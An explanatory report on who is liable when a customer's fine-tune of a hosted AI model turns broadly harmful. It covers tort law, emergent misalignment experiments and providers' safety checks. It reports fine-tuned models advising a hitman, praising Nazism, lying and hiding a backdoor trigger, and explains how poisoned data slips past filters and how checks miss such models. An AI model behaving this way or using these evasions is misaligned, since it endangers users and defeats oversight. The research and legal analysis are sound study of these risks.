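# Who Is Responsible When a Customer's Fine-Tune Makes a Hosted AI Model Broadly Harmful

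## How a hosted fine-tune works and the law it meets

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained AI model on a smaller set of examples, to improve it at a particular job or give it a particular style. Several AI companies sell this as a hosted service. The customer, a business or a private person, supplies the examples. The provider, the company that offers the model, runs the training on its own computers, keeps the new model there and answers requests to it over the internet. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes, and these always remain under the provider's control.

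Training on narrow data can also change a model in areas the data did not touch. When the change is broadly harmful, researchers call it emergent misalignment. A person harmed by such a model may have no contract with the provider or the customer, which makes that person a third party. Both businesses contributed to the harm, since the customer chose the data and put the model to use, while the provider ran the training and produced every answer. Which of them owes compensation is mostly decided by tort law, the law of civil wrongs that do not depend on a contract, and the answer depends largely on what each business controlled.

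### One job from start to finish

*Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a Microsoft guide for software developers, gives the ordinary example of a job that trains GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that Microsoft also hosts, to summarise medical research papers. Suppose a medical publisher runs this job and builds the result into a search tool for clinics. The publisher is the customer, Microsoft is the provider, and a patient whose doctor relied on a wrong summary is the third party. Fine-tuning appeals to the publisher because Microsoft says it raises accuracy from 70–80% to 88–95% and cuts running costs by 30–50%. Microsoft describes no test behind these ranges, though, and they read more like a sales estimate than a measurement.

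The publisher first assembles a file in which each line holds an instruction, the text of a paper and the abstract the publisher wants back. The file can be small. OpenAI, whose own service works in much the same way, accepts a job with ten examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100, while Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* advises supplying hundreds or thousands. The customer alone decides what goes into the file. On upload, Microsoft's system checks the file's format, character encoding and size; separate safety checks follow later in the job. After the upload, the provider has a copy on its machines and can inspect it, but the clinics and the patient never see it.

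Next the publisher picks one of the provider's base models, a training method and a few settings (Microsoft's example makes three passes through the data, one paper at a time). For each example, the provider's computers then compare the model's predictions with the answer the publisher wanted and adjust the weights to make that answer more likely. The run takes minutes or hours.

Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to add to them. If a table of weights W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the tuned model uses W + BA, where B has 4,096 rows but only, say, 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. The correction needs 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the nearly 16.8 million in W. Google Cloud similarly describes the output of its supervised tuning as a new model that combines newly learned parameters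 with the original one. In a legal dispute, a provider can argue that the customer's data produced the part that went wrong, and a claimant can reply that nearly all of the numbers are the provider's. The fraction probably does little to settle the dispute, because a small correction can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

While the job runs, the customer sees progress figures, chiefly the loss (a measure of error) and the share of word fragments that the model predicts correctly. Both figures compare the model with the customer's own examples. A publisher that watches the loss fall can tell that the model's summaries are getting closer to the ones it supplied, but not how the model now answers a question about household chemicals. If something looks wrong, the customer can pause the run on Microsoft's service, and Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*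 gives a command to cancel a run on Google's. The provider owns the machines and can also stop the run.

When training ends, the provider stores the new model and gives the customer a name for it, which on OpenAI's service begins with "ft:", but no copy of the weights. OpenAI and Microsoft also keep the versions from the last three passes through the training data. Each is a working model, and a customer may use a fine-tuned model as the starting point for more training. On Microsoft's service, ordinary users may train a model, but only an owner may deploy it, which gives somebody senior at the publisher a chance to decide whether it goes live. An owner can also skip this decision by turning on automatic deployment, which deploys a tuned OpenAI model once training succeeds.

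The last stage is use. A doctor types a question into the publisher's tool, the tool sends it to Microsoft with the model's name, Microsoft's computers generate the answer, and the tool displays it. Because every harmful answer comes from the provider's own machines, the provider is far better placed to notice trouble than a manufacturer whose goods left the factory years ago. OpenAI's service also keeps some of the evidence, since one of its two main channels for calling a model stores the answers for 30 days by default.

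The publisher knows that its readers are doctors with patients to treat, but the provider lacks this knowledge of the setting and may see only a stream of text from one account. Google has tried to narrow that gap with an anonymised label that customers can attach for each end user, introduced in the 11 November 2026 entry of Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. The label lets Google trace a breach of its rules to one person instead of acting against the customer's whole project. Either company can end the harm once it knows of it. The publisher can withdraw its tool or delete the model, and the provider can stop serving the model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets a notice period of at least six months for a generally available model, with an exception for safety or compliance concerns.

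### When the weights are public

A developer loses most of this control with an open-weight model, whose weights it releases for anyone to download. The publisher could fine-tune such a model on its own computers, and the developer would not see the training file, the finished model or its answers. The developer also could not recall the copies, so it has to take any precautions before release.

Companies also host other developers' open-weight models, and then the host has control. In February 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, added reinforcement fine-tuning (training on scored answers instead of example answers) for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models and Alibaba's Qwen models (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models*, 2026). A month later, it extended hosted reinforcement fine-tuning on a sister service to twelve more models, including some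 from DeepSeek and Meta (AWS, *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026). When a customer fine-tunes GPT-OSS on Amazon's machines, Amazon is the provider, and OpenAI, which made the model, can neither watch nor stop what happens to it there.

### Who still sells it in late 2026

OpenAI opened self-serve fine-tuning of its GPT-3.5 model in August 2023 and later reported that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models. The company is now closing the service in stages. Under its published timetable, organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access on 2 July. The remaining customers will no longer be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

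Existing fine-tunes keep running until OpenAI retires their base model. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions retire on 14 January 2027. A customer who trains one of them in the first days of January will get little more than a week's use, unless OpenAI agrees to sell dedicated capacity, which it says it may do in some cases. Fine-tunes of several other models, among them GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini, had an earlier retirement date, 23 October 2026. Microsoft hosts the same models on its own terms and, according to its schedule as of June 2026, keeps them much longer.

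| Base model | OpenAI ends use of fine-tunes | Microsoft ends new training, existing customers only | Microsoft ends use of fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | 14 January 2027 | 1 April 2027 or later | 1 October 2027 |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | 14 January 2027 | 14 April 2027 or later | 14 October 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 23 October 2026 | 14 April 2027 or later | 14 October 2027 |
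| o4-mini | 23 October 2026 | 16 April 2027 or later | 16 October 2027 |

OpenAI says it is closing self-serve fine-tuning because customers need it less than they did. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes an email to developers in which the company wrote that newer models follow instructions and formats much better, and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". Sawers writes for Tessl, a firm with a commercial interest in the alternatives to fine-tuning, but is quoting OpenAI directly. A customer in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on the company's forum, suspected a shortage of computing power instead. Neither explanation involves liability, and the closure is not evidence that liability caused it.

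According to a post on Microsoft's own blog, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), hundreds of its customers had run trillions of words and word fragments through fine-tuned GPT-4o models by February 2026. But Microsoft scheduled the base models in the table for retirement in October 2026, after which only existing customers may train them. On its mid-2026 lists, new customers could choose among open-weight models from Mistral, Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI, all in preview, and only invited customers could fine-tune GPT-5.

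Google is expanding its hosted fine-tuning. Google Cloud made fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on 20 November 2026, and its *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* covers hosted training of models such as Meta's Llama 3.1. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed Amazon's own Nova and Titan models, seven of Meta's Llama models (counting each size separately), and one Anthropic model, the old Claude 3 Haiku. The French developer Mistral no longer actively supports its fine-tuning service, which Mistral AI's *Fine-tuning API (legacy)* marks as deprecated. Mistral now promotes Forge, a platform for companies and governments that want fuller custom training, which its head of product described to VentureBeat in March 2026.

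So the service is moving to other providers more than it is disappearing. A shutdown also does not end old claims. Someone injured by a fine-tuned model in 2025 can still sue after the provider has deleted it, as long as the legal time limit has not passed.

### What an injured person has to prove

The patient in the example has two main routes to compensation under American tort law, which comes largely from the individual states. One is negligence, which has four elements. The defendant must have owed the patient a duty to take reasonable care. It must have breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable company would have. The breach must have caused the harm, both factually (the injury would not have happened without it) and legally (the injury is of the kind whose risk made the conduct careless). Finally, the patient must have suffered damage, normally to body or property, because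 courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial loss in negligence.

Foreseeability matters throughout, meaning whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected harm of this kind. The patient would ask why nobody at the publisher tested the summaries properly before selling them to clinics. The patient would also argue that a reasonable provider tests a fine-tuned model outside the customer's task as well as within it. Causation is a separate requirement, and a failure to test did not cause the harm if the test would have missed the fault anyway.

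The other route is strict product liability. A business that sells a defective product answers for the injuries that the defect causes, however careful it was. American courts have not settled whether a hosted model is a product or a service, and a patient who gets past that point still has to show a defect. There are three kinds:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, like a crack in one bottle out of a thousand. This fits fine-tuning awkwardly. The training process did with the publisher's file what the provider built it to do, although a claimant could say that a summariser which recommends overdoses departs from anything anyone intended.
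- A design defect affects every item made to the plan. In many states the claimant must point to a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced a foreseeable risk. For a fine-tuning service, a compulsory test of each new model before deployment is the obvious candidate.
- A warning defect is a failure to give adequate instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk, for instance that training on narrow data can spoil a model's behaviour elsewhere.

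In practice, strict liability claims over design and warnings often depend on what the seller could foresee and what it could reasonably have done, which makes them close to negligence claims.

A provider's natural defence is that the customer's data caused the harm. The strongest version of this defence is that the customer's conduct was a superseding cause, a later act that courts treat as ending an earlier actor's responsibility. Courts usually reserve this for acts that were extraordinary or hard to foresee, so a customer's carelessness will not always qualify. The order of events also weakens a hosted provider's defence. The publisher chose its data after the provider had built the service, but the provider then trained the model on that data and later generated the fatal summary. The developer of an open-weight model can make this argument much more easily because it did nothing after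 release.

If both companies are liable, state law determines how much the patient can collect from each. If a jury awards $1 million and puts 80% of the fault on the publisher and 20% on the provider, joint and several liability lets the patient collect the full amount from either one. Whichever company pays can try to recover the other's share, but if the publisher is bankrupt, the provider bears the loss. Under several liability alone, the provider would owe only $200,000 and the patient would go without the rest. Many American states have restricted or abolished joint and several liability, so patients with identical injuries in different states could collect very different sums from the same provider.

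## The insecure-code experiment: narrow training, broadly harmful model

A claim over a harmful fine-tune needs evidence that training a model on one narrow task can damage its behaviour elsewhere. The best-known evidence is an experiment on GPT-4o, made public in February 2025 and published in *Nature* in January 2026. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*) trained the model to write insecure code and then found it giving violent, illegal or deceptive answers to unrelated questions.

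### Six thousand coding answers

The training file paired 6,000 programming requests with replies that consisted only of code containing a security hole. None of the requests asked for a hole, and the replies didn't mention it. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also lets every account on the computer alter the copy.

GPT-4o's weights are closed, so the team trained it through OpenAI's hosted service, as any customer would. As expected, after one pass through the training file, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks, which the original rarely did.

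The team then asked the model eight open-ended questions, none about programming. The questions included what it would do as ruler of the world and how to make money quickly. GPT-4o itself scored each answer from 0 to 100 for harm, and the team discarded answers that made no sense. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original model never did. The fine-tuned model suggested that a bored user try expired medicines from the bathroom cabinet and that a user fed up with her husband consider hiring a hitman. In other answers, it praised Nazi ideology or proposed that AI should enslave humanity. The rate rose to about 50% with GPT-4.1, while the weakest models showed almost no effect.

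The 20% figure somewhat overstates the effect. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the team picked the eight questions afterwards because they brought out interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Few businesses would knowingly sell a product that misbehaved even that often.

### The same code for a classroom

To test whether any fine-tuning could have done the damage, the team trained comparison models. One was trained on the same requests with secure code in the replies, and it did not become broadly misaligned. Another was trained to comply with harmful requests, which researchers call jailbreak fine-tuning. It complied, but it did not produce harmful content unprompted across unrelated subjects, whereas the insecure-code model did so and still usually refused openly harmful requests. The difference matters to an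 injured third party because a jailbroken model generally needs a user who asks for something dangerous, while an emergently misaligned one can give dangerous advice in reply to an innocent question.

The most informative comparison kept the insecure replies but changed the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. GPT-4o trained on this file stayed aligned on the test questions. The code was identical, so it cannot have been the sole cause. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent behind the replies matters. A malicious assistant would secretly add a vulnerability to a user's program, and training on thousands of such replies seems to make the model more like that assistant in general. Anyone checking a customer's file would therefore have to read the requests and replies together.

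Later work weakened this result a little. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the same classroom file and again found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. But when they added a note to each question about preparing class materials for legitimate purposes, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. For GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3%. So a good reason in the training data greatly reduces the effect, but in GPT-4.1 some of it remains and appears when a question resembles the training file.

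### What changes inside the model

OpenAI researchers looked for the mechanism in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They first reproduced the effect, then replaced the insecure code with wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every dataset made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on wrong car advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice, which a human reviewer is more likely to miss, caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice.

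To see what fine-tuning had changed, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, each of which tends to become active on some recognisable kind of text. Out of 2.1 million features, they kept the 1,000 whose activity had grown most after fine-tuning, then strengthened or weakened these one at a time. Ten features strongly controlled misalignment. The most powerful, which the team named the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on passages quoting morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Its activity also separated every misaligned model in their comparison from every aligned one.

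The proposed explanation starts with the model's original training on a vast body of text, during which it learns to imitate many kinds of character, some of them nasty. Fine-tuning then strengthens whatever makes the answers in the customer's training data more likely. If those answers are bad, a nasty character makes them more likely, so training strengthens that character along with its other habits. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* adds that some other internal features weaken during the same training, and that restoring them can make the model behave well again.

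If this account is right, the customer's file activated a pattern of behaviour that the provider's model already contained, which complicates the provider's defence that the customer's data produced the fault. The provider's safety training does not offer much protection either, since Wang's team got similar results from a version of GPT-4o that had never received any. But a provider can fairly say that it had kept the pattern under control until the customer supplied bad answers.

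The same team took the GPT-4o model that had been fine-tuned on insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code, which cut its misalignment score to 0.1%. Training it instead on 120 correct health answers cut the score to 0.5%. A provider could run such a repair after every customer's fine-tuning job at trivial cost, though it might undo some of what the customer wanted.

Benign retraining may repair a model less completely than it appears to. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4o, after retraining on 10,000 benign examples, gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but an instruction to reply in a coding format raised the rate about tenfold, to 0.41%. That rate is still small, though the original model's was zero. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that quick repair in its experiments was largely an artifact of answer length. After evening out the lengths,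 the researchers could push the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) gives an example from a model that handles images, in which benign retraining lowered an answer's misalignment score only from 95 to 55.

### Whether newer models still do it

Replications in 2026 reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but only inconsistently in other models. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and twelve open models on secure and insecure code, and counted a model as affected only if the insecure version was significantly worse than the secure one. GPT-4o was affected, but of the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both very large, were affected in both training runs.

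They also found that most models learned the customer's task before becoming misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the task performance. Saved versions of GPT-4o from partway through a pass aren't available, but training it with a much smaller learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) removed about three quarters of the misalignment with almost no loss of task performance. Betley and colleagues had been more pessimistic about early stopping after watching a Qwen model during training, and it may work better on some models than on others. Early stopping is an obvious precaution where it works. The customer usually chooses how long to train, but the provider sets the defaults and could limit the range.

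Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested newer models in November. They trained eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, on 3,202 test items. For each kind they computed

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before),

so that 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. If a model deceives in 60% of test answers before training and 77% afterwards, the shift is 0.17/0.40, or about 0.43. Averaged over all the datasets and behaviours, the shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B, but only 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, the two most recent models.

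It is too early to conclude that the problem is going away. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the training method reached its attention layers in only 16 of 64 places, so the fine-tuning may have barely changed it. Gemma-4-31B's average shift was low, but its shift for deception was 0.425. The study also covered only open-weight models, so it doesn't show how GPT-5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash would respond to a customer's bad data.

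They also found that, averaged over the eight models, the insecure-code file produced a rate of 0.00 on the eight questions from Betley's original experiment, yet discrimination had shifted by 0.18. A provider that relied on those questions would have passed the models.

### Three kinds of customer

These experiments cover customers with very different degrees of blame. Some want a harmful model, and getting one has been easy. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20 in OpenAI's fees. Ten other examples, which contained no toxic content and only taught the model to put obedience first, worked about as well. Betley and colleagues showed that a malicious customer could also hide the result by training a model to misbehave only when a chosen word appears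 in the user's message. Wang's team at OpenAI warned that incorrect data that looks innocuous might get past a provider's safeguards and poison a model through its fine-tuning service.

A careless customer may want a good model but supply bad data, as when a software firm trains on its old code without checking it for security holes. Such a firm's data would seldom be as bad as Betley's file, in which every reply was insecure, so it matters how much bad data it takes to cause misalignment. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI mixed good and bad answers in files of 6,000 and saw mild misalignment when 75% of the code or 25% of the health advice was bad. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5%, when the ordinary tests still showed no misalignment.

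Dubiński and colleagues found that good data can hide the damage, so those thresholds for code are less reassuring than they look. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture with 20% insecure code. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22.3% when an instruction asked for answers laid out like code. In another test, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was ordinary recipes without fish. The resulting model behaved well towards a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. One bad batch in an otherwise sound file is probably the most realistic form of carelessness, and it is easy to miss with standard questions.

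This finding may not fully carry over to real businesses, because most of the training files in this research came at least partly from language models. When Wang's team used human-written material, they saw broad misalignment only if the tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

For the remaining customers, whose data look innocent, it helps to ask whether the data really are ordinary. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on popular, harmless instruction sets, and both models became more willing to carry out harmful requests, though much less so than after harmful training. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a similar weakening in models that process sound. This loss of refusals is a different and usually milder fault than the one Betley and colleagues found.

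Stronger effects have come from files with something odd about them:

- Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 14,927 number sequences from a model under instructions to be evil, and left those instructions out of the file. The new model gave misaligned answers, most often when a question copied the format of the training data. The sequences often featured numbers such as 666 and 911, which a suspicious reader might have noticed.
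- An earlier experiment that Dubiński's team revisited used 90 answers to personal questions that happened to fit Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner, among some 3,000 ordinary examples. When a question used the same formatting as the 90 answers, GPT-4.1 identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time.
- Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, describes for Live Science how models picked up violent tendencies from other models' training data, although it contained no reference to violence.
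- Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, reworded harmless requests so that a model would tend to refuse them, and kept the original harmless answers. They removed every example that an automatic filter flagged as harmful. Training on the remainder still substantially weakened refusals in three small open models.

None of this shows that a file of accurate, ordinary material, like the medical publisher's abstracts, will make a model malicious, and the comparison models trained on secure code and correct advice are evidence that it won't. The main risk of ordinary data for an innocent customer is weaker refusals, which matter a lot in a chatbot for teenagers but less in a tool that summarises papers for doctors. But a customer can also acquire an odd file innocently, by buying it or by having another AI model write it. If reading the file line by line would reveal nothing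 wrong, as might happen, the customer deserves little blame.

### What providers could have known, and when

| Date | What became public | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Ten examples remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, and harmless data weaken them | Qi and colleagues |
| February 2025 | Insecure code makes GPT-4o broadly misaligned | Betley and colleagues |
| June 2025 | Wrong advice in eight subjects does the same; persona features and a quick repair | Wang and colleagues (OpenAI) |
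| January 2026 | *Nature* article, with a rate of about 50% for GPT-4.1 | Betley and colleagues |
| April 2026 | Fine-tunes that pass standard questions can fail in contexts like their training data | Dubiński and colleagues |
| May 2026 | Gentler or shorter training avoids much of the effect | Schreiber and Goldstein |
| October 2026 | Reworded harmless data pass a filter and weaken refusals | Wang, Hu and colleagues |
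| November 2026 | Two recent open models change least; a single score can miss specific harms | Domingues and colleagues |

OpenAI's knowledge of the risk is the best documented. Qi and colleagues told the company their results before publishing them, within about two months of OpenAI opening GPT-3.5 fine-tuning to the public. From then on, OpenAI knew that an honest customer's fine-tuning job could weaken a model's refusals. Their paper also describes a hypothetical customer who fine-tunes a chatbot for high-school students, trusts the original model's safety too much and ends up facing legal liability.

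Betley and colleagues report that the insecure-code result surprised people in the field, so OpenAI should not necessarily have expected it. A provider can plausibly claim not to have known about emergent misalignment before February 2025. OpenAI could no longer claim this after 18 June 2025 at the latest, when it published *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization*, a plain-language account of experiments on its own model. There is no comparable record of in-house work at Microsoft, Google or Amazon, but all three sell fine-tuning, and the finding was in *Nature* by January 2026. A court deciding what was foreseeable would probably start from these dates.

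A customer such as a medical publisher has little reason to follow machine-learning research, and might never learn of the risk unless its provider mentioned it. Providers also continued to offer GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the models that produced the main results.

### From a laboratory rate to an injury

None of the studies above identifies a person injured by a customer's fine-tune of a hosted model. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, keeps a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on the June 2025 research, *OpenAI Uncovers and Controls Harmful 'Personas' in AI Models* (2025), treats it as a risk of harm. The lack of identified injuries is weak evidence that nobody has been hurt, because a patient who receives bad advice through a clinic's software would rarely know that a fine-tuned model wrote it, let alone what was in the training file.

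The published rates are not enough to estimate how many people a tool would injure. Injuries depend on how many answers the tool gives, what share of them are harmful, and how often somebody acts on a harmful one and gets hurt. The experiments estimate only the share of harmful answers, and only for the researchers' own questions. Some of those questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, are ones a clinic would not ask a summarising tool. Harmful answers also differ in how likely people are to act on them. A doctor would ignore a suggestion to hire a hitman but might well follow a wrong dose. Betley and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may not predict a model's capacity for harm in practice.

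Testing a model with bare questions could overstate or understate the misalignment users see. Businesses often put every question into a fixed template, and may well have used the same template in training. Dubiński and colleagues found the most misalignment under those conditions, so a model that gives no misaligned answers to bare questions could still give them to users.

If the publisher's file contained wrong doses and the model repeats them, the model has learned an ordinary error from the customer's data. The harm is emergent misalignment only if it appears in an area the file did not cover. The patient is equally injured in both cases, but the customer's responsibility is much clearer when the error was in its file.

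The controlled experiments show that bad data can cause broad harm, but someone bringing a claim would still have to show that it did so in their case. This is easier than usual with a hosted model, as long as the provider keeps both versions running, because an expert could ask the original model and the fine-tuned model the patient's question many times each and compare the answers.

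## The checks OpenAI and Microsoft run on customers' fine-tunes

A provider can check a model for problems before anybody uses it, but it has to check again after a customer fine-tunes the model, because fine-tuning may undo the original safety work. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, calls customer fine-tuning "fundamentally at odds" with the original model's safeguards. OpenAI and Microsoft both run compulsory checks on fine-tuned models and describe them publicly. These checks look mainly for offensive or illegal content, so they are better suited to catching a customer who wants a harmful model than one whose unusual data has made a model harmful by accident.

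### OpenAI's test in 13 categories

OpenAI can reject a file before training and can also intervene afterward. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) note in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, that the company moderates training data for explicitly harmful examples.

After training, OpenAI tests the finished model in the 13 categories listed in its *Supervised fine-tuning*. Eight cover hate, hate with threats, harassment with threats, violence, sexual content, sexual content involving minors, instructions for self-harm, and expressions of intent to self-harm. A ninth, "illicit", covers advice on committing illicit acts such as shoplifting. The other four are advice, propaganda, sensitive data and highly sensitive data. OpenAI defines these four by its own policies, so an outsider can't tell exactly what would fail.

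Each category has its own threshold for failed answers. If a model exceeds one, OpenAI blocks it from deployment and tells the customer which category it failed. The customer can then add training examples aimed at that category and try again. Fraser and colleagues reproduce the log of a GPT-4o mini fine-tuning job from June 2025, in which training took about 42 minutes and the test about 13. OpenAI's guide doesn't give the thresholds, the test questions or how many there are. It also doesn't specify whether OpenAI tests the versions it saves from earlier passes through the training data.

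OpenAI also advises customers to run their own evaluations to make sure the model suits their purpose. This makes sense for testing how well the model does its intended task, since the medical publisher knows better than OpenAI what a correct abstract looks like. But the publisher is unlikely to think of asking its summariser how to make money quickly, whereas a company that has studied emergent misalignment would. OpenAI has scheduled its own evaluation platform, Evals, to close on 30 November 2026 and points customers to another tool, Promptfoo.

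### Microsoft's two checks

Microsoft announced its checks in May 2024, along with fine-tuning for GPT-4. The company blog post *Announcing Fine Tuning for GPT-4, AI Studio Support, and API improvements* (AliciaFrame, 2024) gave two reasons for them. Customers worried about removing a model's safeguards by accident, and Microsoft wanted to keep bad actors from doing so on purpose. So Microsoft knew nine months before the insecure-code result became public that an honest customer's fine-tuning job could weaken a model's refusals.

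Before training, according to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, an automated system searches the customer's file for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds any above a set level of severity, the job fails and the customer receives a message naming the categories. After training, Microsoft's system holds simulated conversations with the new model and scores its answers in the same four categories. If the rate of harmful answers is higher than Microsoft considers acceptable, the customer can't deploy the model. Microsoft doesn't charge for a job that fails either check.

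Microsoft says it tests its base models in the same way. In its general safety evaluation service, Microsoft uses one GPT-4o model to send hostile questions to an application and another to label the risk in each answer, from very low to high. The check on fine-tunes uses Azure's built-in risk and safety metrics, so it probably works similarly. If so, it can miss harmful behaviour that the first model's questions don't cover or that the second model fails to label as harmful.

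Customers can't change the thresholds. If a customer pauses a job midway, Microsoft releases the partly trained model only after safety evaluations. The four categories come from a page about GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, but a later transparency note covers models as recent as GPT-5.4. In it, Microsoft repeats that it evaluates both the training data and the outputs of fine-tuned models against fixed thresholds. Both texts are about OpenAI's models, so it's unclear from them whether Microsoft applies the same checks when a customer fine-tunes open-weight models from Mistral, Alibaba or Meta.

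Microsoft keeps only the verdict of each test, deployable or not deployable. Its records therefore don't distinguish a model that barely passed from one that passed easily, which would make it harder for an injured person to show that Microsoft had seen warning signs. OpenAI lets customers view the results of the checks for each fine-tuning job, so a claimant may find more evidence in a case involving OpenAI.

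In the transparency note, Microsoft also warns customers that a fine-tuned model can inherit stereotypes or errors from its training data, and that a model trained only on sport may struggle with other subjects. It advises them to test on a variety of inputs. These warnings are useful, but they would lead a customer to expect that a narrowly trained model might become less capable on other subjects, rather than that it might become malicious.

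### What Google and Amazon publish

Google doesn't describe any required safety test in its guide to tuning Gemini. Customers can look at the training metrics or pay Google to run its evaluation service on the tuned model, an option still in preview. Elsewhere, Google tells developers to test their own models and holds them responsible for following its usage policies. Google may well run checks it doesn't publish, but customers have no public basis for relying on them.

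Amazon has published a little more. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, a fine-tuning job can fail if automated tests find that the model's responses break the licence terms or policies of the company that made the base model. Amazon may charge for the failed job, whereas Microsoft doesn't. The document lists no categories or thresholds for these tests, which appear to be meant to protect the licence. The edition for Amazon's European cloud doesn't mention fine-tuned models, and makes customers responsible for whatever they generate.

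Providers can also monitor a model in use. Amazon says it may run classifiers (programs that sort text into types of harm) on the inputs and outputs of fine-tuned models. In AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*, it says something similar about customised versions of its own Nova models. Google has safety classifiers for logged requests to the models it designates "Advanced AI", and can suspend a customer over repeated or severe abuse. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the account of Fraser's team for "Political Campaigning" partway through their experiment, almost certainly because the benchmark they were using to test safety included ten requests to promote political beliefs.

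Monitoring a deployed model catches harmful output only after the model has produced it, although a filter can still block the answer before it reaches the user. Customers with a good reason can sometimes have these filters loosened. AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025) describes an option for businesses with an approved need to adjust moderation for safety, sensitive content, fairness and security. Protections for children and privacy stay fixed.

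### Harmful answers that fit no category

Most of the shocking answers from the emergent misalignment experiments fall under at least one of OpenAI's categories. Microsoft's list is shorter and has larger gaps. The matches below are an interpretation of the published definitions, since neither company has said how it would classify these answers.

| Answer in the experiments | OpenAI's closest category | Microsoft's closest category |
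|---|---|---|
| Hiring a hitman | Illicit, violence | Violence |
| Praise of Nazi ideology | Hate, propaganda | Hate and unfairness |
| Expired medicines as a cure for boredom | Self-harm instructions, perhaps advice | Self-harm |
| A Ponzi scheme or counterfeiting | Illicit | None |
| AI should enslave humanity | None, unless the answer describes violence | None, unless the answer describes violence |
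| Lying to the user | None | None |
| A recipe with a poisonous fish ingredient | Perhaps advice | None |
| Wrong health or car advice | Perhaps advice | None |
| Code with a hidden security hole | None | None |

Lies and wrong advice matter most for the patient in the example, but they are difficult to catch. A classifier can recognise a racial slur from the words alone, whereas "take 50 mg twice a day" looks like ordinary medical text whether it is right or wrong. To mark it as harmful, the tester needs to know the drug, the patient and the correct dose. OpenAI's "advice" category might cover some of these answers, depending on policies that the guide doesn't specify.

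Even where a suitable category exists, a test can detect the behaviour only if its prompts bring it out. The insecure-code model usually refused openly harmful requests and gave its worst answers to innocent questions, so it would refuse most requests for bomb recipes and pass a test made up of them. Microsoft's simulated conversations may range more widely, but the company hasn't published any of them.

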